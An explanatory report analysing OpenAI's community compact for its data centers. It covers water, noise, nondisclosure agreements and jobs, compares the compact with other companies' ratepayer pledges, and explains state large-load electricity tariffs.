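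Opponents have filed three lawsuits, one alleging conspiracy and racketeering. In November, they also ran a write-in candidate who received almost 1,000 votes. US Senator Raphael Warnock toured the area with a man who lives across the street from the site and called for a moratorium on data centers, according to his office's *Warnock Visits Future OpenAI Data Center Site, Calls for Statewide Moratorium*.

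The county commission still unanimously approved the site plan on November 17, in the second of three reviews, and put off a moratorium on future data centers until January (Statesboro Herald, *OpenAI site plan for $20-billion Effingham County data center passes*, 2026). Barbara Crowder, an 89-year-old resident, told the commissioners that approving the plan was "a sin, a big sin" (Van Brimmer, *Site plan for giant OpenAI data center approved on Georgia coast*, 2026).

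Burdette, whose district includes the site, replied that he also often hears from people who support OpenAI and its contributions to the county. Officials had pushed the company to go beyond the county's design standards, and OpenAI extended a 20-foot earth bank and a strip of vegetation meant to dampen the noise. Burdette said the new plan left him "much more at ease." OpenAI is already preparing the land and expects to start construction in early 2027.

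## What does the compact promise on water, noise, secrecy and jobs?

OpenAI promises to publish each future site's water use, commission independent noise studies, stop making public officials sign secrecy agreements, and publish the number of jobs it expects to create. Most of these are promises to disclose information. OpenAI has not announced national limits on water use or noise, or a minimum number of jobs, so any firm numbers will have to come from the local compacts.

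### How cooling uses water

A data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and evaporating water is often the cheapest way to remove it. In an evaporative system, water picks up heat inside the building and then trickles through a cooling tower outside while fans pull air past it. Some of the water evaporates, and each evaporated gallon carries away about 2.55 kilowatt-hours of heat. The rest returns to the building, but minerals build up in it, so operators have to drain some and add fresh water.

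A closed-loop system circulates the same liquid through sealed pipes, past the chips and then through fan-cooled outdoor radiators. Once filled, the pipes need only small top-ups. The term can mislead because in some data centers the sealed loop transfers its heat to a second circuit that cools by evaporating water in a tower. A closed loop saves most of the water only if the outdoor equipment cools without evaporation.

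Dry cooling usually takes more electricity because a radiator, unlike evaporation, can't cool water below the temperature of the air. On a hot afternoon, a dry system has to run its fans harder and may need chillers, which work like refrigerators. This extra demand comes when air conditioners are already straining the grid. Newer AI chips tolerate fairly warm liquid, so they need less of this extra cooling.

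Power plants also use water, because most coal, nuclear and large gas plants drive turbines with steam that they then have to cool. An efficient gas plant with cooling towers evaporates roughly 200 gallons per megawatt-hour, while wind turbines and solar panels use almost none. The table below compares dry and evaporative cooling at a 1-gigawatt data center that gets all its power from such gas plants. It assumes that dry cooling adds 5% to the site's electricity use and that the evaporative version sheds all its heat through cooling towers.

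| Gallons of water a day | Evaporative cooling | Dry closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling at the site | 9.4 million | Close to zero after filling |
| Gas plants that supply the site | 4.8 million | 5.0 million |
| Total | 14.2 million | 5.0 million |

An American household uses around 300 gallons a day, so the evaporative site alone would use as much water as 31,000 homes. Dry cooling is clearly better for the town's water supply. It is also better overall, because the extra water used by power plants is small compared with the saving. But the power plants would still use about 5 million gallons a day, drawn from wherever they are located.

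### What OpenAI promises on water

OpenAI will write a water plan for each campus and "prioritize closed-loop or low-water cooling," according to the announcement reproduced by Slashdot. It will also publish each site's water use. The Taiwanese news site Yam News (2026) adds in its summary of the compact that OpenAI will explain how it cools each site and manages its water.

"Prioritize" expresses a preference, and OpenAI doesn't say what could outweigh it. A very hot climate, a tight power supply or the cost of the equipment might. "Low-water" is also vague. It could describe a hybrid system that runs dry for most of the year and sprays water on its radiators in hot weather. A 1-gigawatt site that did this on 20 days a year, at the full evaporative rate, would average only about 500,000 gallons a day over the year, but it would use 9.4 million gallons on each of those 20 days, possibly during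 a drought. An annual total wouldn't show these peaks, so a local compact would protect the water supply better if it set a daily limit and required monthly figures.

OpenAI has been more specific about water use at its two newest projects. It says the Ohio data center will have closed-loop, air-cooled systems and no cooling towers that continuously consume water. Once the cooling system is filled, OpenAI expects the site to use about as much water as an office building with a similar number of people, including water for landscaping and washing equipment. It makes nearly the same comparison for its Georgia campus, which it says will also use less water than a warehouse project on the same land and won't divert water from local communities.

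Neither announcement gives a figure in gallons, but the office comparison allows a rough estimate. OpenAI forecasts 2,500 permanent jobs in Ohio. At 15 gallons per worker per day, a reasonable figure for an office, those workers would use 37,500 gallons a day, about as much as 125 homes. That is very little for an 8-gigawatt site. OpenAI's other comparison, with the uranium enrichment plant that used to stand there, is less informative. That plant had to get rid of an enormous amount of heat, so the new site could use less water than it did and still use a lot.

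These are forecasts for buildings that don't exist yet. OpenAI says it will report the Ohio site's expected water use when the design is final. Meter readings from Abilene, where it already trains models, would be a better guide than a comparison with a hypothetical office. Any such figure may also leave out the water used to fill the pipes for the first time and the water used during construction.

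Site-level reporting will leave out the water that power plants use. This matters for the campus in Effingham County, where Georgia Power has proposed gas-fired units at Plant McIntosh. Depending on how Georgia Power cools them, the campus could use hardly any water itself and still add to local demand through its electricity use.

### Noise and construction

Much of a data center's noise comes from its cooling fans, which run day and night. Dry cooling tends to need more fans, so saving water can make a site louder. Backup generators are louder than the fans but usually run only for tests and during power cuts.

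According to Yam News, OpenAI says it will publish construction plans that describe temporary effects such as traffic, noise and lighting. It also promises to publish independent noise studies, with measurements at the edge of the site and in the adjacent area.

OpenAI says it will publish "construction plans and independent noise studies before operations begin and annually afterward," so the first noise study is due before the data center opens. Yam News gives the same timing for the noise studies, but Deutscher reports an earlier deadline, saying that OpenAI will share its plans and noise projections before construction begins. The timing of the construction plans is less clear. Read literally, the promise lets OpenAI publish them any time before opening. But a plan for managing construction traffic is useless after construction ends, so OpenAI presumably means to publish it before work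 starts.

The difference matters for noise because the cheapest fixes come before construction, when a developer can turn the fans away from houses, choose quieter ones, or move a building. Afterward, it is mostly limited to adding walls and silencers or slowing the fans. OpenAI says residents should have a say "while plans can still change," and a noise study released a week before opening would not give them one. Officials in Effingham County got a longer earth bank and more vegetation by pressing for them during the site plan review, before OpenAI had built anything.

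The yearly studies are valuable because large sites, including the Effingham campus, open in stages. If the finished campus has four times as many fans as the first stage, all equally far from a house, the noise at the house will be 6 decibels higher, which most people would easily notice. A single study before the first building opened would not measure that increase.

OpenAI promises to publish the results of the studies, but it hasn't named a maximum noise level or said what it will do if a site is too loud. A local noise ordinance may set a limit, but many ordinances measure sound in a way that gives little weight to low frequencies, and a data center's steady hum can bother people even where it complies. A local compact could set separate limits for low-frequency and nighttime noise, with a deadline for repairs.

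### How nondisclosure agreements work

A developer often approaches a town before buying the land. It may use a code name and a newly formed company, and ask the mayor or the local development agency to sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) before it reveals who it is and how much power and water it wants. Developers have ordinary business reasons for this secrecy. Landowners raise their prices when they learn that a technology company is buying, and a rival might take the site or the spare grid capacity.

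Officials who have signed a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) can't tell residents what is coming, and may not be free to check the company's figures with outside experts. By the time the news is public, the town may have rezoned the land or agreed on tax terms. In Harwood, North Dakota, the mayor had already signed an NDA when residents learned about the data center there.

Secrecy can also continue long after a data center opens. The city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court in 2021 to stop The Oregonian newspaper from obtaining records of how much water Google's data centers used, arguing that the figures were a trade secret. The city dropped the case in December 2022 and released the figures, which showed that Google had used about 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's total.

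### What OpenAI promises about secrecy

OpenAI says in its announcement that it "will not use" NDAs with public officials, but its promise in the compact is narrower. There, according to both Sataua and Yam News, it says it won't require officials to sign an NDA as a condition of discussions or negotiations. OpenAI could still offer one, and officials in a small town that wants the project might not feel free to refuse.

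Both versions allow "narrow protections" for legitimate security information, trade secrets, and proprietary or competitively sensitive information. Keeping camera locations and chip layouts private is uncontroversial, but the category of proprietary or competitively sensitive information could be very broad. While OpenAI is choosing between two counties, its interest in either is competitively sensitive, and so are the amount of power it wants and the price it will pay for land. Towns have usually kept these facts quiet under NDAs. OpenAI hasn't said who decides whether information qualifies, or how long the protection lasts.

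The rest of the compact limits the exceptions somewhat. OpenAI has promised to publish each site's water and electricity use, so it couldn't consistently treat a site's water use as a secret, as The Dalles did for Google. But electricity prices can still be kept secret, because a promise about public officials doesn't stop a utility from filing a contract as a trade secret, as Georgia Power did with its entire contract with OpenAI.

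Officials can also keep a project secret without signing an NDA. Many states' public records laws let them withhold information about companies they are trying to attract. In Effingham County, officials negotiated with OpenAI for months before residents learned about the site. OpenAI's promise to engage residents "early enough to ensure their input shapes project plans" would do more to prevent this than its promise about NDAs, but it sets no deadline. A commitment to disclose the company's name and the project's size a fixed number of days before any public vote would be easier to check.

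### How many jobs will there be?

OpenAI will publish a jobs forecast for each site and report every year on hiring and apprenticeships, but it doesn't promise to meet the forecast.

The most detailed jobs forecast is for Ohio, where Lehane told reporters that the site would create 2,500 long-term jobs with an average salary of $80,000, according to Seetharaman (2026), in *OpenAI kicks off charm offensive to change voters’ view of data centers*. The payroll would be $200 million a year, two and a half times the total of $80 million that OpenAI and SB Energy have promised in community grants there. Pike County has about 27,000 people, so 2,500 jobs would be a big change, even if many of the workers commuted from elsewhere.

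Construction would employ far more people for a shorter time. OpenAI forecasts 35,000 construction jobs over the six years to 2032, but doesn't say whether a job means a year of work or a person hired. If it means a year of work, an average of about 5,800 people would be on the site, and the permanent jobs would provide more work in the long run, since 2,500 people working for the 20 years of the lease is 50,000 years of work. Many of the workers might be there for only a few months if OpenAI is counting people hired.

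OpenAI often counts construction and permanent jobs together. It says the Georgia campus will create "thousands of construction and permanent on-site jobs" and that Abilene is "supporting thousands of jobs." Neither statement gives the number of permanent jobs.

The best independent evidence on staffing comes from Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state. In 2024, its legislature's audit commission, JLARC, found that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center employs about 50 full-time workers, roughly half of them contractors, while building one takes up to about 1,500 workers at the peak of construction. JLARC also found that most of the industry's economic benefit to the state comes from construction.

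By that standard, Lehane's 2,500 jobs would staff 50 typical buildings. Eight gigawatts spread across them would be 160 megawatts each. That is far more than an older data center uses, but AI racks draw about twelve times as much power as ordinary ones, so the forecast looks plausible as a total. The jobs are still few for the size of the investment. If the project costs $50 billion to $75 billion, as the Georgia estimates suggest, that is $20 million to $30 million in construction and equipment for each permanent job. A town that gives up tax revenue mainly to gain jobs should look closely at that ratio.

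The totals also don't show who gets the work. OpenAI and SB Energy say they will "work to prioritize" local workers and contractors, which does not set a quota. The campus has a signed memorandum with North America's Building Trades Unions, and OpenAI plans to work with Ohio's building trades council, schools and veterans' groups on training. These arrangements are most relevant to construction. Electricians and pipefitters can also maintain a data center, but far fewer will be needed once construction ends in 2032. OpenAI's annual hiring report will be more useful if it separates permanent staff from construction workers, employees from contractors, and people who already lived nearby from people who moved there.

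### Does replacing hardware create lasting work?

Lehane argues that AI data centers differ from older ones, which he describes as "some version of a black box in a pasture." Seetharaman reports that their owners will need to update the hardware every three to five years, which Lehane says will be a source of continuing jobs.

At 120 kilowatts per rack, 8 gigawatts of computing equipment would fill about 67,000 racks. Replacing all of them every three to five years means replacing 13,000 to 22,000 a year, or 37 to 61 a day. For each one, workers have to drain the cooling lines, disconnect and remove the old rack, then install and test the new one.

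If each hardware replacement takes 40 hours of labor, which is a guess, the work would occupy 270 to 440 people full time. If it takes 100 hours, the range would be about 670 to 1,100. Either way, replacing hardware would support steady jobs in a rural county, though probably a minority of the 2,500. The rest would have to come from maintenance, security and running the site.

Several things could reduce the number. Racks are becoming more powerful, so the same 8 gigawatts may fit into fewer of them. Specialist crews may travel between sites and take their wages home. Owners may also keep hardware longer than Lehane expects. Large cloud companies typically spread the cost of their servers over five or six years in their accounts, and a company short of cash has good reason to delay an upgrade. Most of the money spent on an upgrade goes to chipmakers, and very little of that will reach southern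 Ohio.

JLARC's figures come mostly from data centers without this kind of equipment, so they can't show whether AI sites need more workers. Abilene will provide better evidence when its first chips reach the end of their useful life.

### "Compute campus"

OpenAI bases its new name for these sites on the claim that they provide lasting work for skilled workers and local suppliers. A spokesperson told Sataua that the goal was "lasting local jobs and economic development beyond our facilities."

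OpenAI was considering the name "AI compute campuses" as opposition grew, and it reportedly expected the 2028 presidential election to become an "AI issue," according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI considers rebranding data centers to 'AI compute campuses'*. Developers have long used "campus" for a group of data center buildings, and in January OpenAI referred to the "AI campuses" that Microsoft builds for it. The bigger change is that OpenAI has dropped the words "data center," which had become a liability.

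Adamson, the brand strategist, thinks this will fail. "You can't rename your way out of a problem," he told Sataua. He compared it to Facebook renaming itself Meta, which he thinks was partly an attempt to escape public anger at social media. Facebook was still a social media company afterward. He thinks a new name works best after the product has improved, because people then have a reason to look again. He also thinks "campus" raises expectations too high, since residents may picture researchers at work and find a building full of servers and power equipment.

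Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, expects the new name to confuse people at first and then make no difference. Once they understand what a developer is building, he said, they will still see "a big ugly thing in my neighborhood" that uses water and raises their energy costs. They could be wrong about water at the Ohio and Georgia sites if those sites use as little as OpenAI says. A year of published meter readings would be more likely to change their minds than a new name.

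## How does the pledge compare with earlier promises by OpenAI and others?

The November compact protects other customers from canceled projects better than OpenAI's January plan did, but it covers fewer sites and promises less about prices. In January, OpenAI said its operations would not raise people's electricity prices, while in November it promised only to pay its own costs, which is easier. Microsoft and Google have made promises similar to the November one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went further and said it would also pay for price increases caused by its demand.

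### OpenAI's promises from January to November

OpenAI published its Stargate Community plan on January 20, 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI unveils plan to keep data-center energy costs in check* (2026). Each Stargate site would get its own plan, shaped by residents, but OpenAI committed to paying its own way on energy at every site "so that our operations don't increase your electricity prices."

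How it would do this depended on the site. OpenAI might fund new power plants and grid upgrades, bring its own power and storage, or cut its use when the grid was under stress. It offered these as examples, so it didn't have to use any particular one. It also set no schedule for reporting results and offered no financial assurance in case a project fell through.

On August 7, OpenAI (2026) wrote to Governor Abbott, who had set out standards for data centers in Texas. The letter was more specific about who would be protected. OpenAI said its projects' infrastructure costs would not fall on "residential or small-business customers," which leaves out factories, hospitals and other large users. It promised to "work to support" new power plants but did not promise to pay for them, and it didn't mention how its demand would affect market prices. OpenAI also told Abbott that his standards largely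 matched what it was already doing, so it probably didn't expect them to cost much.

The letter did add an offer to share information about the public incentives OpenAI receives. That is useful in a state where both candidates for governor wanted to end the tax exemption for data centers.

The compact added the financial assurances, an annual progress report for each site, and publication of each site's electricity and water use. Deutscher describes the compact's electricity promise as a repeat of January's. That is right about grid upgrades, but January's promise also covered other people's electricity prices.

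### Did the scope narrow?

The pledge's wording became narrower. The January plan covered every Stargate site, and OpenAI's examples were Port Washington, Saline and Milam County, which all involve other developers. The August letter covered "OpenAI-developed projects," which would include Milam County but probably not Abilene, where Crusoe is the developer. The compact covers only future sites that OpenAI owns and operates. Of the sites announced so far, probably only Effingham County qualifies.

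OpenAI may intend the compact to add to the January plan rather than replace it. EconoTimes reports that the new commitments extend the work begun in January. If the January plan still stands, residents of Saline can hold OpenAI to it, but they have no assurance that the company will post collateral or report every year.

At leased sites, OpenAI can't rewrite a utility contract that another company has signed, and it may need the landlord's permission to publish meter readings. These are practical reasons to be more cautious about existing leases than about owned sites, but weaker reasons to leave out future leases.

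### What other companies promised

Microsoft announced its plan a week before OpenAI did. Bisnow reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, set out five steps, including working with utilities to ensure they have enough capacity. Microsoft said it would ask utilities and regulators to set rates that cover the full cost of new power plants, transmission and grid upgrades for its AI data centers, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Joins Microsoft in Pledging Data Centers Will Not Shift Energy Costs* (2026).

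An approved rate binds Microsoft like any other customer, even if the company later loses interest in its pledge. Asking for a rate still sounds weaker than promising to pay, because a commission can refuse the request or miscalculate the rate.

Anthropic followed on February 11. SiliconANGLE (2026) suggests that rivals' promises had put pressure on Anthropic, while New York senators were proposing a temporary halt to new data center permits. Anthropic promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers, including the share that utilities would otherwise pass on to consumers. The promise covers sites that partners develop for Anthropic's own work. If OpenAI's compact used the same standard, it would cover the Ohio project. Where Anthropic leases space in existing data centers, it says only that it is "exploring further ways" to deal with the effect on prices.

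Anthropic plans to pay for grid upgrades through its monthly electricity charges, so others may have to cover part of the cost if it leaves early. If an upgrade costs $120 million and Anthropic pays for it evenly over 20 years, closing the site after five years would leave $90 million unpaid, ignoring interest. Anthropic's pledge doesn't mention collateral or exit fees. OpenAI's financial assurances offer better protection against this risk, at least for projects that it delays, shrinks or cancels.

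In March, the Trump administration brought several companies under one set of terms, the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it. They agreed to:

- build, bring or buy enough new power for their data centers, and pay its full cost
- pay for all the new power lines and other delivery equipment their sites require, including upgrades to the wider network
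- negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay for the power and equipment brought online for them whether they use it or not
- hire and train local workers
- make backup generators available during shortages, whenever possible

The White House pledge fills some of the gaps in OpenAI's compact. The compact doesn't mention power plants, but OpenAI has already agreed to pay for new ones by signing the pledge. The compact also doesn't clearly cover a data center that opens on schedule and closes ten years later. Under the pledge, OpenAI would keep paying for what the utility built. The pledge is less clear about a company that cancels while the utility is still building, because the equipment isn't online yet, but OpenAI's financial assurances address that case. The pledge doesn't require companies to report anything.

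Google announced its first Wyoming data center on the same day as OpenAI's compact. Walter (2026), in *Investing in Wyoming’s infrastructure, energy and workforce*, puts the investment at $17 billion. Google will pay for all the power the site uses, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Google pledges millions in local taxes and STEM grants for Wyoming project*, reports that it will also pay for infrastructure. Ehsan (2026), in *Google Is Spending $17 Billion on a Wyoming Data Center*, notes that the promise applies only to this site.

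Google had promised much the same in Minnesota in February, when it said it would pay all the costs of its electric service at a planned data center in Pine Island (Kobor, 2026, *Google is coming to Minnesota and advancing clean energy goals*). Google's fees to the utility Xcel Energy will fund 1,400 megawatts of wind power, 200 megawatts of solar, and batteries that can supply 300 megawatts for up to 100 hours, according to Trellis.

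In the table, a dash means that neither the published terms nor press accounts of them mention the subject.

| | OpenAI, January | OpenAI, November | Microsoft | Anthropic | White House pledge | Google, Wyoming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites covered | Every Stargate site | Future US sites it owns and operates | Its AI data centers, including those it builds for OpenAI | Sites developed for its own work, including by partners | Data centers the signers build | One |
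| Site equipment | Yes | Yes | Yes, through rates | Yes, through monthly charges | Yes | Yes |
| New generation | One possible method | Not clearly | Yes, through rates | Will work to match its needs | Yes | Yes, new gas turbines and fuel cells |
| Wider price effects | Promises no increase, but no repayment | Not clearly | — | Will estimate and cover them until new power is online | Promises protection, but no repayment | — |
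| Protection if a project is canceled | — | Financial assurances | — | — | Pays for power and equipment once online | Long-term contracts |
| Flexible demand | One possible method | Yes, no amount | — | Yes, no amount | Backup generators | — |
| Reporting | — | Annual, with electricity and water use | — | Unscheduled updates | — | — |

### Who pays when demand raises prices?

In the hypothetical capacity market described earlier, a new 1,000-megawatt customer paid about $44 million a year for its own capacity and raised everyone else's costs by $730 million. Any of these companies would pay the $44 million, but they have said different things about the $730 million increase.

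OpenAI's January plan, read literally, promises that the company's operations won't raise electricity prices. But the plan only lists ways to avoid an increase and doesn't explain how anyone would measure or refund one. The White House pledge has the same problem. Its signers agree to protect consumers from "price hikes due to data center energy and infrastructure requirements," but the specific terms only require them to add supply, pay for equipment and help during shortages.

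Adding supply can work very well. If 1,000 megawatts of new capacity opened on the same day as the data center, the price in the example would barely change, and nobody would need to calculate compensation. But a power plant takes about four years longer to build than a data center, and in that time other customers in the example would pay an extra $2.9 billion.

The new supply also has to be available when the grid needs it. A data center that draws 1,000 megawatts around the clock uses about 8.8 million megawatt-hours a year. A 4,000-megawatt solar farm in a sunny place could produce that much over the year, but it would produce nothing on a January evening, when demand may peak. So a company could truthfully say it had matched its electricity use with new generation and still push up the price of capacity. Neither Anthropic nor the White House pledge specifies whether new power has to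 match a data center's use hour by hour or only over a year.

Anthropic's promise is the most useful here because it covers the years before new power arrives. Anthropic says that until then it will work with utilities and outside experts to "estimate and cover demand-driven price effects from our data centers." If the 1,000-megawatt customer had brought 600 megawatts of new capacity online, and the price rose in proportion to the remaining 400, the increase would be $8 per megawatt per day instead of $20. The customer would then owe everyone else about $292 million a year.

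That estimate gets harder to agree on when several companies build at once. Suppose two identical data centers open in the same region. One alone would raise the capacity price from $100 to $130, and both together would raise it to $140. Removing either would lower the price by only $10, so each company could correctly claim to have caused only $10 of the increase. If each paid that amount, they would cover $20 of the $40 increase, and households would pay the rest. The problem is realistic, because a small part of the planned capacity also caused most of the price increase in the Texas model. A fair rule would have to divide the whole increase among all the data centers, which no company can do alone.

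Anthropic also hasn't explained how it would get the money to customers of other utilities in the same market. Its promise is therefore unproven, but the company has identified the right cost and accepted responsibility for it. In January, a group of Democratic senators including Chris Van Hollen of Maryland introduced a bill that would require AI companies to pay for any increase in electricity prices, SiliconANGLE reports.

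OpenAI could instead promise that new power plants will be running before each stage of a data center opens, or that it will limit its demand until they are. The supply cuts it accepted in Georgia are a step toward this.

Google's Wyoming project is an example of matching supply to demand. Reuters' *Google plans $17 billion Wyoming data center amid rising threats of curbs* (2026) lists Tallgrass Energy, Black Hills Energy and American Electric Power among the partners. The site will draw on new gas turbines and 702 megawatts of fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it. Because these plants are meant for the data center, it should compete less with other customers for existing supply. Google will still depend on the plants opening on time.

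The project will also use a lot of gas. Tallgrass is building a pipeline branch to the site that can carry 419,000 dekatherms a day, according to Measured AI, a research firm that follows data center construction. That is a little under half a percent of US gas use. None of the promises in the table covers the cost of heating a home with gas, and even Anthropic's is limited to electricity.

### Which promises have companies carried out?

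The best evidence so far comes from Wyoming, where Google was putting up money months before its announcement. In April, it agreed to advance cash to Cheyenne Light, the Black Hills utility that will serve the site, for ordering generating equipment with long delivery times. The balance reached $285 million by the end of June, and in July the two companies raised the limit to $377 million, according to Measured AI. Google is also paying for a $20.5 million substation that has been under construction since June.

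Google's advance was refundable, so it was weaker protection than it looks. If the deal had collapsed, Cheyenne Light expected to borrow or raise money from investors to repay Google, and it could have been left with equipment it had no use for. The cash helped the utility order early but did not guarantee it against cancellation. When OpenAI offers "financial assurances," residents elsewhere can check whether they would cover a cancellation.

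The risk shrank in October, when Black Hills and Google signed supply agreements that run through 2048, according to Enerdata's *Black Hills signs deal with Google to supply 2.7 GW* (2026). Google's contract for the fuel cells lasts 20 years and requires Google to pay whether or not it uses the power. An unregulated subsidiary of American Electric Power owns most of the fuel-cell plant, so Cheyenne's households are not responsible for its construction cost.

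These protections matter more in Cheyenne than they would in a big city. Cheyenne Light's record demand was 439 megawatts, and the Google site was designed to draw 1,800. Black Hills plans to spend $1.8 billion on gas-fired generation for Google (Pattanaik, 2026, *Black Hills to invest $1.8bn in gas power for Google data centre*). Cheyenne Light had about 41,000 customers when it began working on a special rate for large data centers. They could not absorb the cost if Google left, because it comes to about $44,000 per customer.

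That special rate dates from 2016, and Cheyenne Light wrote it with Microsoft in mind. It puts very large customers in a separate class, charges each one the costs it causes, and requires each to secure generating capacity equal to at least 115% of its peak demand. For an 1,800-megawatt site, that is 2,070 megawatts. In June 2026, the utility asked the state commission to add a transmission rule that would take effect in January 2027. Large customers would pay for all the new lines built for them and a share of the existing network. They would also commit to ten-year demand forecasts, post collateral, and pay a fee if they left early.

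*Bright Horizon utility lands Microsoft data center deals amid Wyoming buildout* (Howland, 2026) reports new agreements between Microsoft and Cheyenne Light, which is working on about 3 gigawatts of data center projects in the near term. This fits Microsoft's January promise, but the rate is almost ten years older than the promise, so it isn't evidence that the promise changed anything. Better evidence would be Microsoft requesting a similar rate in a state where utilities still pass connection costs on to all their customers.

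OpenAI's clearest step is its contract in Georgia, which includes a minimum bill and supply cuts, two terms the January plan had left open. The site won't take any power until 2028. Data Centre Magazine reports that OpenAI also plans a Georgia Community Compact, written in consultation with residents and local organizations.

For the older Stargate sites, OpenAI's January plan mostly described what its partners were arranging. In Wisconsin, for instance, the partners promised at least $175 million for local infrastructure and water restoration. OpenAI could best show results now in Abilene, where the data center is already running. It quoted the city's mayor as saying that the site would use half as much water in a year as the city uses in a day. The compact doesn't require OpenAI to publish meter readings, which could confirm that claim and show how much electricity the site draws when the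 Texas grid is under strain.

The first real test of Anthropic's pledge will be an estimate of how much one of its data centers has raised local prices, followed by a payment or bill credit to the people affected. A utility filing would be the most convincing proof, because consumer advocates could challenge the calculation.

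## What does the policy blueprint ask governments to do?

The blueprint asks governments to make every large data center developer pay its own electricity costs, guarantee those payments in advance, and disclose more to the public. It also asks them to help developers build by easing grid connections, speeding up transmission projects, and offering tax incentives for clean electricity. Several states already have cost rules similar to those OpenAI proposes.

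| Who would act | What OpenAI proposes |
|---|---|
| State utility commissions | Require large customers to cover their costs and provide financial assurances |
| Utilities and grid operators | Make connection easier for sites that can safely cut their power use during shortages |
| Congress | Speed up transmission upgrades, and restore and expand tax incentives for clean electricity |
| States and local governments | Limit nondisclosure agreements, publish the terms of tax incentives, and recover benefits when developers fall short |
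| Developers and employers | Report on water, energy, noise and hiring, share purchasing plans early, and use hiring forecasts to train residents |

Most of this list comes from EconoTimes. Deutscher adds that OpenAI wants governments to offer AI companies incentives to use less power when the grid is under stress.

### How a large-load tariff works

A state commission would probably carry out the first proposal through a large-load tariff, a published set of terms for every customer above a certain size. Such tariffs have multiplied since early 2025, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory research described in Martucci (2026), *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules*. The details vary, but most tariffs cover the same four issues.

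The first is how long the customer must stay. A developer might sign up for 1,000 megawatts for 12 years, with a ramp schedule that adds 250 megawatts in each of the first four years. With the schedule, the utility knows when to have equipment ready, and the developer doesn't have to pay for 1,000 megawatts while it has only one building.

The next measure is a minimum bill, which charges a data center for a set share of the power it requested even if it uses less. In the earlier example, a utility's fixed costs rise from $800 million to $1,100 million a year when it builds for a 1,000-megawatt data center. Every customer pays $220 per kilowatt a year, so the data center owes $220 million if it uses all the power it requested but only $110 million if it uses 500 megawatts. A tariff with an 85% minimum would charge it for at least 850 megawatts, or $187 million.

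The table shows what a home that draws 3 kilowatts at the peak would pay, assuming other customers cover whatever the data center doesn't. The home paid $600 a year before the data center arrived.

| Data center's rate per kilowatt | Power it uses | Minimum bill | Data center pays | Home pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $220 | 1,000 megawatts | None | $220 million | $660 |
| $220 | 500 megawatts | None | $110 million | $743 |
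| $220 | 500 megawatts | 85% | $187 million | $685 |
| $300 | 500 megawatts | 85% | $255 million | $634 |

The minimum bill prevents most of the increase in the home's bill caused by the data center's unused power, but the home still pays $85 more than before. Most of that $85 comes from the rate, because the data center pays the average of $220 per kilowatt but costs $300 per kilowatt to serve. An article in American Affairs favors charging new customers at least the cost they add. If the data center paid $300 per kilowatt with a 100% minimum, the home's bill would stay at $600.

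The developer also has to post collateral, which can be cash, a letter of credit or some other guarantee. If the tariff requires three years of minimum bills, that is $561 million. Finally, a customer that leaves early owes an exit fee. A data center that closed halfway through its 12-year term would have $1.1 billion in minimum bills left. A tariff could set the fee at that full amount, or lower if the utility can find another buyer for the power.

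Even the full exit fee applies only during the 12-year contract. After that, the data center could leave without paying a fee, while customers paying off the example's $3.2 billion of equipment over 40 years would still owe about $2.2 billion. For a household, the length of the contract may matter more than whether the minimum is 80% or 90%.

### Which costs would the rules cover?

"Pay your own way" is hard to turn into a rule. Severin Borenstein, an energy economist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in the Energy Institute Blog's *Protecting Ratepayers from Data Centers Is, Well, Complicated* (2026) that it works neatly only when a data center shares its part of the grid with no one else. Elsewhere, a substation upgrade may also help nearby customers. A transmission line may have room for a data center today, but using that room has a cost if other customers will need it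 in a few years.

A commission that adopted OpenAI's proposal would therefore still have to choose between charging a data center for every upgrade it makes necessary and charging it a share based on use. In the Texas model described earlier, data centers charged by peak use paid only 30% of the transmission costs they caused.

Neither method would stop data centers from raising market prices, and Borenstein questions whether the rules should prevent this. Nobody expects natural gas exporters to compensate Americans for higher gas prices, and nobody asked oil and gas frackers to repay older producers when their output pushed prices down. Higher prices move money from buyers to sellers and, in an ordinary market, attract new supply. This is a fair challenge to the idea that whoever causes a price increase owes compensation. But high prices are harder to defend when new supply takes years to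 arrive, as it does in the PJM region, and households can do little but pay in the meantime.

The blueprint's other proposals could ease prices indirectly by adding supply or reducing peak demand. Borenstein discusses a more direct approach, requiring data centers to bring their own new capacity, which he finds promising but complicated. OpenAI accepted a version of that requirement when it signed the White House pledge in March, but neither EconoTimes nor Deutscher lists it among the rules OpenAI now wants for the whole industry.

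### The rules Ohio already has

Ohio's utility commission approved a tariff for AEP Ohio in July 2025 that closely resembles the one in the example and remains the best-known model. It applies to new data centers above 25 megawatts, which must pay for at least 85% of the power they say they need for up to 12 years, including a four-year ramp-up period. They must also show that they can afford this, and they owe an exit fee if they cancel or can't meet their obligations.

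The tariff cut data center requests to AEP Ohio from about 30,000 megawatts to about 13,000. Some developers had probably filed the same project with several utilities, and others may have been hoping to find a tenant later. A utility that had built for all 30,000 megawatts would have left its customers with a large amount of unused equipment.

If SB Energy buys the first 800 megawatts for the Pike County site on these terms, it will have to pay for at least 680 megawatts even if the computers sit idle. That minimum would protect households whether or not OpenAI and SB Energy keep their promises. But AEP Ohio only delivers power, so the minimum covers its charges for lines and substations, not the regional capacity price, which has been the bigger problem for Ohio households.

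### Texas and the federal government

Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025. The law covers new customers of 75 megawatts or more and is meant as much to keep the grid reliable as to divide costs. Developers must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that they control the land, put up financial security, and disclose whether they are seeking power for the same project elsewhere in the state. The grid operator can order them to cut their power use in an emergency.

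The law is in force, but one of its most important parts depends on the state's utility commission, which must review how Texas charges for transmission and has until December 31, 2026, to amend its rules. Replacing the current formula, which is based on four summer peaks, could be worth more to Texas households than anything in OpenAI's blueprint.

OpenAI's blueprint proposes much the same terms for connecting large electricity customers as Energy Secretary Chris Wright did in October 2025. Wright asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission and wholesale markets, to consider taking charge of how customers above 20 megawatts connect to the transmission network. Under his proposal, those customers would pay for all the network upgrades that the grid operator's studies assign to them, and any willing to have their supply cut would get a faster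 review.

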